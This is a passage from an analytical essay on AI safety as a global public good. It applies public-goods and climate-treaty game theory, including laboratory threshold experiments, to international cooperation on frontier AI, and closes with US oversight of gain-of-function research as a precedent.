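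The reply also assumes that California's law makes developers much more careful. There is reason to doubt this, because a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the state cannot block a release. If the law has little effect on developers' decisions, it protects foreigners as much as residents, but only slightly.

American state laws undercount foreign harms mostly in enforcement and reporting. Laws in the EU, South Korea and China also undercount them in regulators' mandates and in the range of models covered, and the EU does so in its definition of the risk as well. Some of this would be easy to fix. California could allow foreign governments to receive its reports, and a federal law could require the Commerce Department to warn any country in danger. It would be harder to make officials spend time and political capital on the safety of people who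 cannot vote in their country.

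## What kind of global public good AI safety is

A lower risk of AI catastrophe protects every country, so each government can hope that another will do the work. How much harm this does depends on the kind of work. Ten countries can pool their money for safety research, but if one of them lets a dangerous model out, careful regulation in the other nine cannot make up for it.

### Why countries leave the work to one another

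The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954. He argued that no system of market prices could supply the right amount of them, because people who can enjoy a good without paying gain by hiding how much they want it. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes the phrase "false signals" for this behavior. Governments negotiating over who should pay for AI safety have the same reason to play down their fears.

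The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates free-riding with two people who both want a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 while the other listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and they get no station.

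Within a country, the state can tax both of them. Voters may well agree to this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, nobody can free-ride on a vote about whether everyone must pay. No world government can tax countries in the same way.

The size of the group also matters. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) calls a group "privileged" if some member has enough at stake to provide the good alone. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) applies similar reasoning to an alliance between two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants for itself, which is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought, so Little Atlantis buys none. The alliance still has too little defence, because Big Atlantis ignores the benefit to its ally.

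NATO roughly fitted this pattern. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7%, despite having a higher income per head than Germany, which spent 5.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the United States also had military interests outside the alliance. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%, which Zeckhauser later attributed to its colonies. A country spends more on a shared good when the spending also serves its own separate interests.

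### How efforts combine

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other possibilities, in which only the smallest or only the largest contribution counts. Barrett, in *Why cooperate*, a 2007 book, sorted global public goods in much the same way. Suppose three countries put 8, 5 and 1 units of effort into protection:

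| Type of good | What decides the result | Protection | Whose extra unit would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-effort | The sum of all efforts | 14 | Any country's |
| Weakest-link | The lowest effort | 1 | Only the country at 1 |
| Best-shot | The highest effort | 8 | Only the country at 8 |

With an aggregate-effort good, nearly everyone does too little. If each additional unit of effort costs $1 billion and gives each of three countries protection worth $600 million, a country that pays for a unit alone loses $400 million, even though the three together gain $800 million. The remedy is to share the cost. At about $333 million each, all three gain, provided that none can back out after the others have paid.

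With a weakest-link good, the shortfall comes from the country that does least. The other two waste a total of 11 units of effort, since protection would still be 1 if they each cut back to 1. If the third country is willing but poor, the other two can solve this by funding its effort. Suppose a unit of protection is worth $2 billion to each country. The other two could give the third $4 billion to reach 5 units, and each of the two would gain protection worth $8 billion.

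A best-shot good needs one willing leader, and everyone else's own efforts add nothing. But the leader may stop too early without help, because raising protection from 8 to 9 costs it $1 billion and is worth only $600 million to it. If the other two countries each contributed $300 million, all three would gain.

Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. If your own link decides the outcome, you cannot leave the work to somebody else. Hirshleifer thought this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the group's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports laboratory experiments in which people decided one after another, and the results strongly supported the prediction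 about underprovision. These experiments are only suggestive about governments, which respond to voters and rivals as well as to their own payoffs.

Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods. A country threatened by a large asteroid would probably pay to deflect it even if nobody helped. The two views are compatible once countries differ in size. If several countries have similar stakes, each can wait for another to act. If one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost, the work will probably get done, up to the level that suits that country. That country may still delay because, as Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book, leaders would rather have another capable country pay.

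### When one country does too much

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes free-driving, which is nearly the opposite of free-riding, where too little is produced of something that everyone wants. In free-driving, one actor imposes a choice on everyone because acting alone is cheap or profitable for it, and the result is too much of something that many countries don't want. Weitzman's example is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A single medium-sized economy could do this for an estimated $8 billion or so a year, even if most other countries feared the side effects.

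Building frontier AI costs far more, but developers expect to earn the money back, so they have a similar incentive to go ahead. The project described earlier, with its 1 in 5,000 risk of catastrophe, is an example of free-driving. The United States would approve it, although the world as a whole should refuse it.

Weitzman proposes that countries vote on projects, with a supermajority needed for approval. Suppose a project would harm each country that opposes it three times as much as it would benefit each supporter. If 70 countries out of 100 are in favour, the opponents would lose 90 units and the supporters would gain 70, so the project should not go ahead. It becomes worthwhile only when more than 75 countries support it, so a 75% voting rule gives the right answer without any country having to pay another. Weitzman calls the paper exploratory and its assumptions very strong. For AI,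 the assumption that the United States or China would let other countries outvote it is the hardest to accept.

### Can secrecy make safety a private good?

AI safety may not be a public good, because a company can keep its safety methods to itself. If Anthropic or Alibaba found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, it could treat the method as a trade secret. Economists would then call the method a club good because, like a film in a cinema, it can be shared without being used up, but its owner can withhold it.

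A developer can keep a safety technique secret, but it cannot limit the resulting protection to paying customers. Suppose two developers each have a model that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and one of them invents a technique that halves the risk. If the inventor keeps the technique secret, the total risk falls from about 2% to about 1.5%, and everyone in the world benefits, including the rival company. If the inventor shares it, the total falls to about 1%, so secrecy forgoes half of the possible reduction.

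Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, draw a similar line. The 16 co-authors, from institutions that include Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, look for public goods at three levels:

- the safety and reliability of AI systems themselves
- scientific knowledge about AI and how to govern it
- institutions, such as shared procedures for responding to incidents.

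They treat safe systems as a fundamental public good and leave open whether knowledge is also one or only a tool for providing safe systems. Experts, computing power and money are tools that countries can run out of or refuse to share.

Blomquist and colleagues also argue that owners can restrict access to safety knowledge only for a time, because AI researchers have traditionally published their work openly. That tradition may not last if safety methods become commercially valuable. Whether an owner can exclude people from something depends on law and technology as well as on the thing itself. Broadcasters once had no easy way to stop people listening to the radio without paying, but digital technology has given them one.

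Secrecy can also increase the supply of safety research. A company has a reason to fund the research if keeping the results secret lets it sell a safer product than its rivals, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies will invest less if everyone expects them to give the results away. A government could preserve this incentive and still let others use a method by paying the company that has already developed it to share it.

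The secrecy objection holds for some measures. Warning only American hospitals about a software flaw protects Americans, and so does a national vaccine stockpile. These are national goods, and a purely self-interested government has good reason to provide them.

Some of the broader candidates that Blomquist and colleagues list, such as human agency and AI that serves humanity's interests, are harder to accept as public goods. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on some kinds of cloning, on which people disagree. The theory works best for outcomes that people everywhere recognise as good for them. Avoiding mass death is clearly such an outcome, but governments disagree widely about what beneficial AI would do.

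### Sorting the parts of AI safety

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn 2016), a post on the research site AI Impacts, was an early attempt to apply Barrett's types to AI. The site now credits the post to Michael Wulfsohn, though an older copy of the page names Katja Grace. Wulfsohn assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligent AI. On that assumption, he classed the technical problem of making AI safe as a best-shot good and thought governments would probably make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing.

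Wulfsohn worried more about stopping a government from seizing the benefits of AI for its own country or its leaders' allies. This is what Barrett calls mutual restraint, in which countries must agree not to do something. Wulfsohn hoped for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons. Companies still lead AI development ten years later, so these predictions remain largely untested.

AI safety now covers several kinds of work, which belong to different types:

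| Part of AI safety | Closest type | Who is likely to do too little | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing safe techniques | Best-shot | Countries that expect another to pay | A willing leader, with help from others |
| Preventing any reckless deployment | Weakest-link, with free-driving | The least careful home state | Agreed limits and enforcement |
| Limiting total hazardous activity | Aggregate-effort | Nearly everyone | A shared limit that divides the burden |
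| Securing model weights | Weakest-link | The least secure holder of a dangerous model | Security assistance |
| Detecting incidents | Mixed | Anyone who pays for monitoring that others use | Wide coverage and shared warnings |

#### Safe techniques

A discovery needs to happen only once. If one laboratory learns how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, others can use the result at little extra cost. Wulfsohn therefore classes technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods, as do Blomquist and colleagues.

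Safety research doesn't fit the best-shot model perfectly, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. If three independent teams have a 30%, 20% and 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 47%. The second and third teams add 17 percentage points, whereas under a pure best-shot rule they would add nothing. Research also builds on earlier research, which makes it partly an aggregate effort. And a safety technique protects nobody until developers use it, so even a very good one can fail because one company ignores it.

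#### Reckless deployment

One release can be enough to cause a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry while its competitors bear most of the losses. Even if developers mean well, when ten of them each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases such a model. A harmful mistake becomes more likely as more people are able to act alone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

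Protection here depends on the least careful actor, as with any weakest-link good, but Hirshleifer's optimism does not apply because it assumes that the weakest member wants to be stronger. A government that permits a reckless release may expect to profit from it, which makes this a free-driving problem too. Paying for better regulators there would do little if the government were already rich and preferred speed. In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint needs no cost-sharing, but agreements are hard to enforce, which describes this part of AI safety well.

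Few countries can be the weakest link at present. A country with no frontier developer cannot release a frontier model, so safety depends mostly on the less careful of the United States and China, rather than on the least careful of nearly 200 countries. As the same capabilities get cheaper, more countries will be able to cause a disaster, and an agreement between the United States and China will protect the world less.

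#### Total hazardous activity

Some risk grows with the total amount of dangerous activity, wherever it happens, much as warming depends on total emissions. Suppose companies around the world carry out 100 training runs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1%, and halving the number of runs halves it, no matter which countries cut back. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the resulting incentive problem, in which the benefits of caution are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a product's use or pays for emergency capacity.

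The aggregate-effort classification is the most doubtful of the five. Training runs are not equally dangerous, and the most advanced ones may carry most of the risk. If one run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and 99 others have a combined chance of about 1%, stopping the one does about as much good as stopping the 99. The danger would then come from a few reckless projects, which a limit on total activity could miss. The aggregate-effort rule fits ordinary misuse better, since a thousand poorly supervised AI agents give criminals more opportunities than a hundred.

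#### Model weights

A thief who wants a dangerous model will steal it from whoever guards it worst. If three companies hold equally capable models and their security scores are 8, 5 and 1, the first two companies' security hardly matters. This makes model security a weakest-link good, the category in which Barrett places the securing of nuclear materials.

Assistance is more likely to work for preventing the theft of model weights than for preventing reckless deployment. A company whose weights are stolen loses a valuable product, so it already wants good security and may lack only the skill or the money. A government may still refuse to help a rival country's developers if it wants to spy on them.

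The weakest-link rule applies only among models with similar abilities, because stealing an old model does not give a criminal the abilities of the newest one. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, guarding similar models no longer keeps its abilities from anyone.

#### Incidents

Detection is a best-shot good when the evidence is visible from anywhere. If an AI system has copied itself across the internet, for example, one capable team can find it and warn everybody. Detection is closer to an aggregate-effort good when investigators need many small reports to see a pattern. For warning signs inside a company, it is a weakest-link good, because monitoring in Britain cannot reveal what a developer in Shenzhen keeps to itself. Blomquist and colleagues stress this last case and call for basic monitoring wherever companies develop or use AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*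 (2026) likewise says the value of incident reporting depends on whether it covers the relevant actors and activities.

Detection is a global public good only if whoever detects an incident also tells other countries. California's law gives Kenya no right to a warning, so even excellent detection in California could remain a local good.

### Would one country pay for everyone?

The United States has the most advanced AI companies and much to lose, so it could be the large member that makes the world a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might provide some safety for selfish reasons, for example by enforcing standards that suit its interests and preserve its technological lead. Foreigners would benefit even though nobody had consulted them.

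A self-interested American government would have reason to pay for cheap safety research even if no other country contributed, but not for many of the more expensive measures, such as a long delay in AI development. So the world is a privileged group (one in which some member has reason to provide the good alone) only for the cheap measures.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is more pessimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes his view that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Americans would die in a worldwide catastrophe like everyone else. But a government can want the world to be safe and still want its own companies to move fast, so it may fund safety research while allowing risky releases for the sake of profits. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately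 may also provoke each other to race, which would undo some of the protection they had provided.

Private benefits will influence which safety work gets done. Just as Portugal paid for an army it needed in its colonies, a developer will pay for safety work that makes its product more reliable. The developer has much less reason to pay for monitoring that would mainly protect people who never use the product.

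### Three difficulties with the label

Blomquist and colleagues see three difficulties in treating AI safety as a global public good, one of which is that it can dilute accountability. If safety is everybody's responsibility, a home state can blame the lack of international agreement for its own inaction. Sorting the parts of AI safety by type weakens this excuse, because a safety rule that only Washington and Beijing can enforce does not require an agreement among 190 countries. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that nuclear and aviation safety began with national rules and became international later, so governments need not wait for one another.

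Safety work can also make AI more capable. Research into how a model reaches its answers might help engineers catch deception, but it might also help them build a more powerful model. If a technique makes each training run 25% less dangerous but leads companies to carry out twice as many, the total risk rises by about half. The usual advice for a best-shot good, to find the solution and give it to everyone, could then increase the risk.

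Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with work that is easier to separate from capability, such as testing procedures, monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans. Alignment research, which aims to make advanced systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is much harder to separate. For this research, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure to share the main safety principles while protecting sensitive details. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. A country that pays for safety research through an international agreement would need a way to check for this.

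The remaining difficulty is fairness to developing countries. Strict requirements could delay their access to useful AI or make it harder for them to build their own, although they have done little to create the danger. Climate negotiators responded to a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Promises of future abundance are a poor answer to countries that have so far gained very little from AI and have little say in how it develops.

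How unfair a requirement is depends on what it covers. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies, and Kenya would lose only the benefits it might have had from their next models. A requirement to monitor AI use in every country would burden Kenya more, since it would need trained staff and equipment. Rich countries would have a selfish reason to pay for these, since a gap in Kenya's monitoring could endanger them too.

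## Climate change free-riding as a model, and where it fails for AI

Climate change is the best-studied case of governments free-riding on one another. Economists have modelled the problem, tested the models on volunteers playing for money, and watched countries negotiate two major treaties. Several obstacles to cutting emissions also hinder cooperation on AI, but the two problems differ in important ways.

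### The emissions game

In a simple model of climate free-riding, ten equal countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. Cutting costs a country 3 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone therefore loses 2. If the other nine cut, the tenth gets 9 by doing nothing and only 10 − 3 = 7 by joining them. Each country is better off by 2 if it keeps emitting, whatever the others do, so nobody cuts and everyone gets zero. If all ten had cut, each would have gained 7. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

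*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimates how far free-riding reduces countries' efforts below the global optimum. A country that considers only itself will set a carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon multiplied by its share of world output. With ten equal countries, the average price would be 10% of the globally optimal price. With countries' actual sizes, it is about 12%.

### Why treaties stay small or shallow

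No court can force a country to join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) calculates how many countries will stay, assuming that members decide together and cut emissions only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. In the emissions game, three members would each get 3 − 3 = 0 from cutting, so they would not cut. Four members would each get 4 − 3 = 1. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and the country that left would drop from 1 to 0, so all four stay. A fifth country would get 4 by staying outside and 2 by joining, so the treaty stops growing at four.

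In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of cutting divided by the gain to each country. Here is the result for ten countries when cutting costs 3:

| Gain to each country from one country's cut | Members of the treaty | World's total gain if all ten cut | Share of that gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 70 | 40% |
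| 2 | 2 | 170 | 20% |

Climate treaties achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when there is most to gain. Members can discourage each other from leaving by threatening to stop cutting emissions if anyone does. But when each cut is very valuable, the remaining members do better by continuing to cut after someone leaves. Every member knows this, so the threat is hard to believe.

Countries could threaten something harsher, such as ending the treaty forever if anyone cheats. But if one of ten members cheated, the other nine would still get 9 − 3 = 6 each, and carrying out the threat would reduce that to zero, so they would be tempted to forgive the cheater and start again. Barrett therefore counts only threats that countries would want to carry out.

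VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes the predicted treaties as either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". The exact numbers depend on treating all countries as identical. Under other assumptions about costs, a large treaty can survive even when the gains are large.

Almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett argues that it had an easier task than a climate treaty because the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to win over poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it, and it restricted trade with those outside countries.

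### Changing the payoffs with a tariff

In the emissions game, a country gains 2 by refusing to cut. A penalty of more than 2 would reverse its choice. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from countries outside the club. For one example, he assumes a price of $25 a tonne and a club that every other high-income country has joined. The net effect on the United States each year would be:

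| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | Loses $1.2 billion | Gains $7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff | Gains $35.5 billion | Loses $8.6 billion |

A small tariff also benefits the countries that impose it by improving their terms of trade. Members therefore have a reason to carry out this threat, whereas abandoning their own emissions cuts would hurt them.

In Nordhaus's simulations with 15 regions, no region joined the climate club without a tariff on outsiders. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff failed to bring everyone in, because many regions found it cheaper to pay the tariff than to cut emissions. Retaliation by outsiders, which Nordhaus assumes will not happen, is a large obstacle, and so is the change in trade law that he thinks the tariffs would require.

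A club also has to deal with leakage, which occurs when restricting an activity in some countries increases it in others. A steel mill may relocate, or lower demand for oil in one country may make it cheaper for others to burn. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found average leakage of 14%, so a cut of 100 tonnes would lower world emissions by about 86. With charges on the carbon content of imports, the average fell to 6%. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan's 2019 study of trade data found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing. On these estimates, leakage offsets only a small share of the emissions cuts from unilateral climate policy.

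### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries but had no effective way to keep them in. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in a lecture, according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus* (2014). The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, as one would expect of a broad treaty under Barrett's theory.

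Those targets fall well short of the agreement's goals. Global emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assessment reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If countries kept all their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15% by 2035, but keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would require a 45% cut. That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes a year in 2035, or 6 billion for the easier goal of staying below 2°C.

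Countries are also on course to miss their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. It describes collective action as stalled for five years. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. According to Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, UNEP expected the US departure to cancel about 0.1°C of projected progress.

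This record fits the free-riding model, but other causes contributed. The United States has repealed climate rules that were probably worth keeping for Americans alone, which free-riding cannot explain. The model also does not account for some of the good news. UNEP found that solar and wind power had grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. In the emissions game, if new technology lowered the cost of cutting emissions to 0.8, down from 3, each country would cut for its own benefit without a treaty.

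### How a danger line can turn free-riding into coordination

The model so far assumes that each tonne of emissions does the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that emissions above a certain threshold cause a catastrophe. If everyone knows where the threshold is and countries are together cutting just enough to stay below it, then one country's refusal to cut would bring the catastrophe on everyone, including itself. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that large emitters such as China and the United States would then each have a selfish reason to cut, provided they trusted the others to do so. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

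Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people behave in this situation in a 2008 experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. When the chance of loss was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one did, and at 10%, none did.

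The result at 10% was not really a failure, because the protection cost more than it was worth. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, but if nobody paid, each kept €36 on average. At 90%, students in a group that paid nothing kept only €4 each on average, yet half of the groups still missed the target.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied what players knew about where the tipping point was. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to avoid the tipping point, every member lost €15. Players could announce how much they planned to contribute, but the announcements weren't binding.

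Ten groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, and the other forty knew only a range around 150. A player who skips an expensive chip saves €0.95. When everyone else is doing enough to be safe, the table shows what skipping it costs that player on average:

| Chips needed | Average loss from skipping one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
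| 140–160 | €0.75 | None |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted, once the average loss fell below €0.95. When the range of possible thresholds is wide, a single chip is unlikely to determine whether the group avoids catastrophe, so each player is tempted to let the others contribute, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Trust also collapsed. When players knew the threshold exactly, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but only 18% did with the widest range. Earlier work by the same researchers found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

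Scientists might narrow the range by detecting early signs of danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, using a version of Milinski's game. At a target of $120, 90% of groups that knew the target would have succeeded, compared with 30% of groups told it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to $108–$132, success rose to 70%, although with only ten groups in each condition this could be chance. A vaguer warning, of $84–$156, raised it only to 40%.

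*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people in which some groups learned that the threshold was closer than they had thought. Those groups contributed much more, but the paper concludes that this might not be enough to stop them from crossing it. Uncertainty lowered contributions when the average target was 150 tokens, but not when it was 100.

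The players in these experiments were students playing for a few euros. Unlike governments, they had no voters, armies or industries, and they all had equal stakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the location of the line matters than of how often real countries would succeed.

### Where cooperation on AI should be easier

Blomquist and colleagues apply the free-riding model directly to AI safety and suggest climate action as a precedent for AI institutions and funding. In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace rejects a closely related model, arguing that people too readily describe AI development as an arms race, which has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If a system would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody has a selfish reason to build it first. Several features of the problem determine which description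 fits, and three of them favour cooperation.

**Fewer countries have to agree.** An agreement between China and the United States would cover roughly 40% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but nearly all the computing power used to train frontier AI models. Barrett also shows that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in a repeated game. If one stops cooperating, the other has no reason to continue alone, so its threat to stop as well is believable. This advantage will shrink as more countries become able to build dangerous models.

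**The country taking the risk could destroy itself.** Nordhaus estimates that a country suffers, on average, less than 10% of the damage from its own emissions. Americans would make up an even smaller share of the deaths in a worldwide AI catastrophe, about 4%, but each would lose far more than from a tonne of carbon. If the AI project worth $10,000 to each American had a 1 in 100 risk of killing everyone, the United States would have reason enough to stop, whatever China does. This is close to Grace's case. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the United States would go ahead, and the free-riding problem would return. A country's own exposure therefore does most to discourage it from taking the risk when its government believes the risk is high.

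**The harm from AI would come sooner and more suddenly than the harm from climate change.** People who cut emissions today pay for benefits that mostly go to later generations, which Nordhaus treats as a second kind of free-riding. An AI catastrophe could kill the voters and leaders who took the risk, so they have more reason to prevent it. But voters can see the climate changing with every flood and heatwave, whereas an AI catastrophe might come without a smaller disaster first. On balance, sudden harm should make cooperation easier if governments take the danger seriously beforehand.

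### Where cooperation on AI should be harder

**Nobody knows where the danger begins.** One estimate puts the threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a range wide enough to cause trouble in Barrett and Dannenberg's model. AI has no agreed scale for measuring such a threshold, and experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations determines which developers the law covers, not which models are dangerous.

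Suppose each advance in AI is worth $1 trillion to a country, and crossing the line would cost it $50 trillion. If the line is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten advances, the next one carries an expected loss of $5 trillion, and the country should stop. If the line could lie at any of the next hundred, the expected loss is only $0.5 trillion, so the country goes ahead. It continues until 50 possible positions are left, and by then there is an even chance that it has already crossed the line. If it had counted a worldwide loss of $500 trillion, the expected loss from the first advance would have been $5 trillion, and it would never have started. Whether a government counts foreign losses therefore matters more when the line's position is uncertain.

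Better tests of dangerous capabilities could help, but the experiments suggest that a vague warning would achieve little. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) similarly argues that deep uncertainty makes tipping points ineffective as triggers for climate action.

**There may be no second attempt.** The Kyoto Protocol failed, but countries were able to try again with the Paris Agreement, 18 years after Kyoto. UNEP still describes a path on which temperatures overshoot 1.5°C and return to it by 2100, although some of the damage would be permanent. Human extinction would be irreversible, and nobody can recall published model weights. This makes prevention more valuable, but it also weakens the usual way of enforcing an agreement, which is to punish cheating in the next round. If a secret training run caused a catastrophe, there might be no next round.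 Countries could still punish harmless violations that they detected.

**Cheating is harder to detect.** Governments can estimate one another's emissions from the fuel they burn. Large AI training runs also leave traces, because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But the same data centre can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. They would find it even harder to see whether a company has tested a model properly or is using it internally. When detection is poor, penalties must be larger to deter cheating. In the emissions game, a penalty just above 2 is enough if countries catch every cheat, but it must exceed 8 if they catch only one in four. Barrett thought the main difficulty with environmental treaties was getting countries to join, since most obey the treaties they sign. With AI, checking compliance could be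 just as hard as getting countries to join.

**Going first could bring a large prize.** A country that refuses to cut emissions saves the cost of cutting, but it wins nothing that other countries then can't have. A country that continues with AI while its rivals pause could gain a commanding military or commercial lead. If that lead were worth 10 in the emissions game, the gain from refusing to cooperate would rise from 2 to 12, and the penalty would have to be six times as large. The gain could also grow as more countries agreed to pause, because the one that continued would face fewer competitors, whereas in the emissions game it stays at 2 however many countries cut. Of the seven differences, this is probably the main one that makes cooperation harder on AI than on climate change, except where governments think the winner would die along with everyone else.

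### Could a club work for AI?

A group of countries could copy Nordhaus's climate club by penalising any country that refused to meet an agreed AI safety standard. His simulations suggest that this would work better for cheap requirements than for expensive ones. Compulsory testing and incident reporting resemble a $25 carbon price, which a small tariff can support. A long pause in frontier development is more like a $100 carbon price, at which many regions would rather pay the tariff than join.

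A small tariff helps the countries that impose it, but sanctions against AI itself would hurt them. A country that refused to buy American or Chinese AI would lose a useful service, and one that refused to sell chips to the United States or China would lose revenue. Members of an AI club would therefore be safer relying on general tariffs. Even then, they would be threatening the world's two largest economies, either of which could retaliate.

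## National oversight of pandemic-risk pathogen research as a precedent

For more than a decade, the US government has decided which experiments with dangerous microbes it will fund. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other microbe to learn how it might become more infectious or cause worse disease, partly to prepare vaccines. Oversight of this research is probably the closest parallel to national regulation of frontier AI, because one government approves the work but an escaped virus could kill people everywhere. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations for the 1977 influenza pandemic.

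### From a funding pause to a ban

The controversy began in 2011 with work on H5N1 bird flu by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both concluded that the virus could become contagious among people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended against publishing the papers. Journals published both papers in 2012.

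In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had to advise on a study of the risks and benefits and recommend how the government should judge future proposals (NSABB, 2015). The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework requiring a panel of officials to review the riskiest projects before HHS funded them, though the panel reviewed only a handful.

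In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that applied to all federal funders and required researchers and universities to make the first check for risky projects. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for work likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent board will review borderline proposals and advise the funding agency.

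| Step | Who decides | What it covers | Deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | White House | Federally funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No calculation |
| 2016 assessment by Gryphon Scientific | Nobody; it informed the NSABB | The same viruses | Counted |
| 2017 framework | HHS, advised by a panel of officials | HHS-funded work on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Not mentioned; risks weighed against benefits to society |
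| 2024 policy | Funding agencies, after checks by universities | Federally funded work on a wider range of pathogens | Not excluded |
| 2025 executive order | The president | Federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function work | No calculation; refers to American lives |
| 2026 policy | Funding agencies, advised by an independent board | Federally funded work on any biological agent | Not excluded, but the stated purpose is to protect Americans |

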